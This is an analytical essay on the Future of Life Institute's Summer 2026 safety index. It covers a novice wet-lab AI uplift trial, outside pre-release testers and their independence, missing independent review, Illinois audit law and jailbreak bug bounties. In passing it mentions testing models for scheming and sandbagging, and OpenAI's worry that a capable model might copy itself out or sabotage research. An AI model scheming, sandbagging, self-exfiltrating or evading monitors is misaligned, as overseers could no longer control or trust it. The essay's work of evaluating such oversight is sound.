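Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work were small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, was a pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a single procedure. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

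Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and those who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

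The trial therefore does not show that AI gave no help. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were so low that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The result still matters for tests like TroubleshootingBench. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The novices in the AI group could use o3, but the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that 77 forecasters and specialists had expected, on average, 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish.

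Google DeepMind used the trial to examine the gap between test scores and real-world risk, which is a fair use of a study on older models. But it would be wrong to treat the trial as a measurement of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A newer model might avoid the errors that held the novices back, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. Participants also used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so if one of the three companies gets credit for the trial, all three should.

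Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for manipulation by measuring how much conversations with the model changed participants' beliefs compared with a non-AI method. FLI recorded this as a dangerous-capability evaluation, not an uplift trial. That seems right under its definition, since the participants were the targets of manipulation and weren't using AI to cause harm. But the statement that no company ran an uplift trial for its flagship leaves out this controlled study with human participants, which tested the model that the panel was grading.

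### Should every model have its own trial?

The best argument for running a new trial each time is that capabilities change quickly and a trial cannot simply be rerun like a benchmark. But trials take time, and METR reports that four new frontier models came out while the 153-novice trial was running. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, six days before the Summer 2026 panel received its evidence on Opus 4.7.

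The METR researcher accepts that running a trial for every release is infeasible and proposes about two large trials a year, each covering several models, with ordinary benchmarks for the releases in between. Skilled staff are a bigger constraint than money. The 153-novice trial cost $1.9 million, within the range for leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. Most of that cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is comparatively easy.

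This schedule makes sense only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back, so it has a much stronger reason to wait for a trial before releasing them.

A company that relies on an older trial, or on a trial of another model, should have to show that the new model is no better at the tasks the trial covered. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model, and by the same logic, a trial on a company's strongest model could cover its weaker ones. But a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at a particular task. Opus 4.7, for example, beat the generally stronger Mythos Preview on one of two manipulation tests.

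## Outside testers and independent review

The index's three outside checks (pre-release testing, independent review and bug bounties) don't depend on one another. In Summer 2026, for example, OpenAI had plenty of outside testing but no outside review.

The protein test on which GPT-5.5 did worse than random guessing shows how independent review differs from outside testing. A reviewer with access to OpenAI's logs could find out whether the model was incapable of the task or had misunderstood the instructions, and whether OpenAI was right to treat the score as reassuring. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5's biological capabilities from outside with its own questions. Those tests could reveal a great deal about the model's knowledge of virology without explaining the protein score.

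### Who tested the models

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 grading sheet names outside testers for four of the nine companies.

| Company | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest access | Payment | Publication of pre-release findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Pre-release versions, with the model's written reasoning | Not specified | Not specified | Allowed after company review |
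| OpenAI | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, US and UK government institutes | Helpful-only model | Two to three weeks | Offered to all; some decline | Needs company approval |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Model with safety filters off | Two to three weeks | Yes | Company writes a summary |
| Meta | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Helpful-only model | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

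OpenAI gave the fullest account of outside testing. Apollo Research looked for scheming and for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), while Irregular tested hacking ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested biology and hacking. The UK institute tested hacking and also saw prototype safeguards, the design of OpenAI's monitoring system and the monitoring models' written reasoning. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly. OpenAI attributed this to METR's limited capacity and to a longer joint project on AI research and loss of control.

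Anthropic's only listed outside tester ran open-ended hacking tests and audited behaviour that might indicate misalignment. One reviewer complained of a "minimal external footprint". The sheet lists no outside test of Opus 4.7's biological capabilities, although Anthropic concluded that those capabilities required its stricter safeguards. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics worked with Anthropic on one biology test, but as a partner in Anthropic's own evaluation.

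Google DeepMind's outside testers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as hacking, manipulation and loss of control. The company switched off the filters relevant to each tester's field. This gave testers less access than a helpful-only model would have, because the model they used was still trained to refuse harmful requests.

Meta's list is the longest, but some of the work it covers did not measure dangerous capabilities. Scale AI tested whether the model resisted harmful requests, and Handshake AI tested whether it resisted jailbreaks. The four organisations that worked on biology also helped with threat modelling, test design and interpreting results, so they were partly consultants to Meta's own testing programme.

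None of the four companies reported giving testers the deepest access that FLI's survey asks about. Beyond access to a helpful-only model, the survey lists an interface for training the model further without safety checks, and direct access to its weights or internal activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). Testers who can't train a model further can't use one of the main techniques for eliciting its capabilities. The EU's code of practice lists access to activations as an example of adequate access. It also requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

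FLI found no outside pre-release testing at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and Z.ai told FLI that it had commissioned none. Yet in Winter 2025 FLI had credited Z.ai with "a meaningful step toward external oversight", partly for letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored. The two findings are compatible because evaluators can be free to publish their results without having access to a model before its release.

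Z.ai's answer is also ambiguous. The question asks about testers with no financial or governance ties to the company, so a company that used only paid testers could truthfully answer no. The printed survey still lists GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's model, although the panel graded GLM-5. Even so, the answer most likely means that no outsider tested GLM-5 before its release.

### How independent the testers are

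The index's four dimensions of independence are affiliation, choice of method, control over access and freedom to publish. On affiliation, the Future of Life Institute asked companies in 2026 to describe each tester's financial ties, governance ties and "material commercial dependency", meaning heavy reliance on the company for business. It aimed to record all outside testing and judge its independence separately. Other questions cover access and publication, but none covers who chose the methods, so reviewers had the least information about that dimension.

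In its answer, OpenAI lists METR and the two government institutes as free of all three kinds of tie. It lists Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular only as free of governance ties, which suggests that they have financial ties to OpenAI and depend on it for business to some extent. OpenAI also used Gray Swan and FAR.AI to search for jailbreaks, but did not classify their ties.

Anthropic and Meta did not describe their ties to their testers. This matters little for Anthropic, whose one listed tester is a government body, but more for Meta, which bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025.

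An outside testing firm might have no governance ties to OpenAI, choose its own methods, and receive the same fee whatever it finds, but still need OpenAI's approval to publish anything from the pre-release period. The fixed fee would remove any direct reward for a favourable result, though the firm may still want to be hired again. OpenAI would still control access and publication.

The approval rule is the bigger problem for the public, because it can distort the published record even if every tester is honest. Suppose ten firms test a model and three find something alarming. If the company approves all seven reassuring reports and only one of the alarming ones, the public sees one alarming report in eight instead of three in ten.

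OpenAI points out that testers can publish without approval if they repeat their work on the released model. But by then the company has already decided to release the model, and its safeguards are usually on. OpenAI also cites METR, which published findings from a pre-release period after a company review and said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. This is good evidence about that report, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has blocked others.

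The US and UK institutes aren't paid for their testing, but according to OpenAI, they prefer to keep some of their findings private. They have the strongest claim to independence from the company, yet the public may learn less from them than from a paid firm that publishes its results.

The panel objected to the payment and selection of testers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that they pay testers. Meta may well pay some of its eight testers too, but it did not disclose whether it does.

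Both companies reply that payment never depends on the result. Google DeepMind adds that it pays testers to compensate them fairly, and that it checks them for governance and commercial ties. OpenAI does not regard free use of its models as a financial incentive, because testers mainly use them for the tests. These replies address the charge that the companies buy favourable findings, but not the complaint about selection, since each company still picks its own testers and Google DeepMind vets them itself.

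Banning companies from paying testers would probably make matters worse. METR takes no money from OpenAI, and it lacked the capacity to test GPT-5.5. If companies could use only unpaid testers, governments and groups with other funding would do most of the work. Letting testers publish freely would help outsiders more, because they could then judge a paid tester's work.

### Testing after internal use

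OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 after broad internal deployment, when many teams at the company already had the model for normal use. OpenAI did not choose the survey's intermediate answer, which was for companies whose outside tests on scheming, situational awareness and hacking had all come before that deployment.

By OpenAI's own reasoning, it matters whether outside testing finishes before internal use begins. The company told FLI that once a model is highly capable at hacking, internal use is itself a risk, because a sufficiently autonomous model with the wrong inclinations might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.5 as "High" in hacking. It reported no evidence that the model had such inclinations or enough autonomy to act on them, and it described an automated monitor that reviews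 the work of its internal coding agents. But these are OpenAI's own checks, and outside testers had not finished theirs when broad internal use began.

Results from earlier testing may no longer apply at release, because the model can still change. OpenAI gave testers both early versions and final candidates, so it could have required one round of testing before broad internal use and another before release. FLI recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

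FLI wrote that OpenAI was the only company to disclose the timing of outside testing relative to internal deployment. But FLI's grading sheet shows that Meta also disclosed this, answering that its outside tests finished before broad internal deployment. Meta did better than OpenAI on this point. Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave no timing.

There is little basis for identifying a trend in when outside tests took place, because the Future of Life Institute's published summaries of the two 2025 editions don't compare their timing. The Institute's Summer 2025 survey did already include three questions on internal deployment.

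### The missing review

The Summer 2026 sheet lists independent review of safety evaluations as "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. In its written findings, the Future of Life Institute makes the slightly softer claim that "almost no company" secures genuinely independent review. One comment was that Google DeepMind had "no formal audit", and another was that Anthropic had "no independent audit". Anthropic's safety framework includes commitments to third-party audits, but the index counts promises under Safety Frameworks. An A on the 2026 grading scale requires independent review, so no company could have met the description of that grade.

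Companies can reasonably withhold some details of their biology tests, because those details could help an attacker. This is also the best argument for independent review, since a reviewer bound to secrecy could read the dangerous material, check the scoring and tell the public whether the company's conclusion followed from the results.

In the first edition of the index, in 2024, the Future of Life Institute reported that experts wanted third parties to validate risk assessments at every company. In Summer 2025, the reviewer who doubted that companies would detect dangers in time also blamed "minimal overall investment" in third-party evaluations. The institute advised Google DeepMind to invest more in such evaluations and be more open about them.

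*Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* (Hardin, 2025), FLI's press release for the same edition, credited OpenAI and Anthropic with progress on external assessment of their safety frameworks. However, a framework is a company policy, and an outsider can assess it without checking any test results. In Winter 2025, FLI urged OpenAI to create "more and stronger open channels for independent audit" and xAI to accept meaningful external oversight. The next edition listed no independent review for either company.

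### What Illinois will require

Illinois will soon require a related kind of audit under Senate Bill 315. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reported on June 9 that the bill had passed with broad support and was awaiting the governor's signature. JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), so it was not yet law when the panel received its evidence on June 3.

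The Future of Life Institute summarised the audit rules for the panel. From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that qualifies after that date has 90 days to comply. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, and must receive all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law.

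The auditor mainly checks whether the company substantially complied with its legal duties, which centre on its own safety framework. These duties include publishing summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model. An auditor could therefore discover that a company skipped a test it had promised or failed to disclose a result.

FLI's indicator covers more than the Illinois audit because it includes the quality of the tests and how the company interprets them. The auditor has much more to check when a company's framework is demanding, so a company that promised little in a vague framework could pass the audit with weak tests.

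The law is also less strict about payment than the panel was. A company may pay its auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the outcome, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their payments to testers this way. But the law forbids an audit if either party has a financial interest in the other, which should rule out Scale AI as an auditor of Meta. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, whereas FLI looks for findings published without redactions.

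California, New York and Illinois also require large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The requirement covers only disclosure, so a company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

### Bug bounties

Bounties mostly test a model's safeguards after release, and they can attract many more people than a pre-release test. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 sheet lists five companies with bounty programmes, but the programmes pay for different things.

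Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats its safeguards across many harmful biological questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the programme's biology questions. Both programmes require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Google's programme is open to almost anyone, pays up to $20,000 and lets researchers decide when to disclose a fault, though it expects advance notice.

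xAI pays for conventional security faults, such as flaws that expose users' data, and explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety issues. Someone who found a way to make Grok explain how to build a weapon would earn nothing. Since the index mainly credits bounties for behavioural faults, xAI's programme should count for little.

FLI praised Meta because its bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the grading sheet describes a programme that is limited to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data, and has not been updated since the release of Muse Spark. If the sheet is accurate, Meta's programme is closer to xAI's than to Anthropic's.

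FLI found no public programme at the other four companies. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 ran until June 22, almost three weeks after the panel received its evidence, so reviewers could credit OpenAI for offering the bounty but not for its final results.
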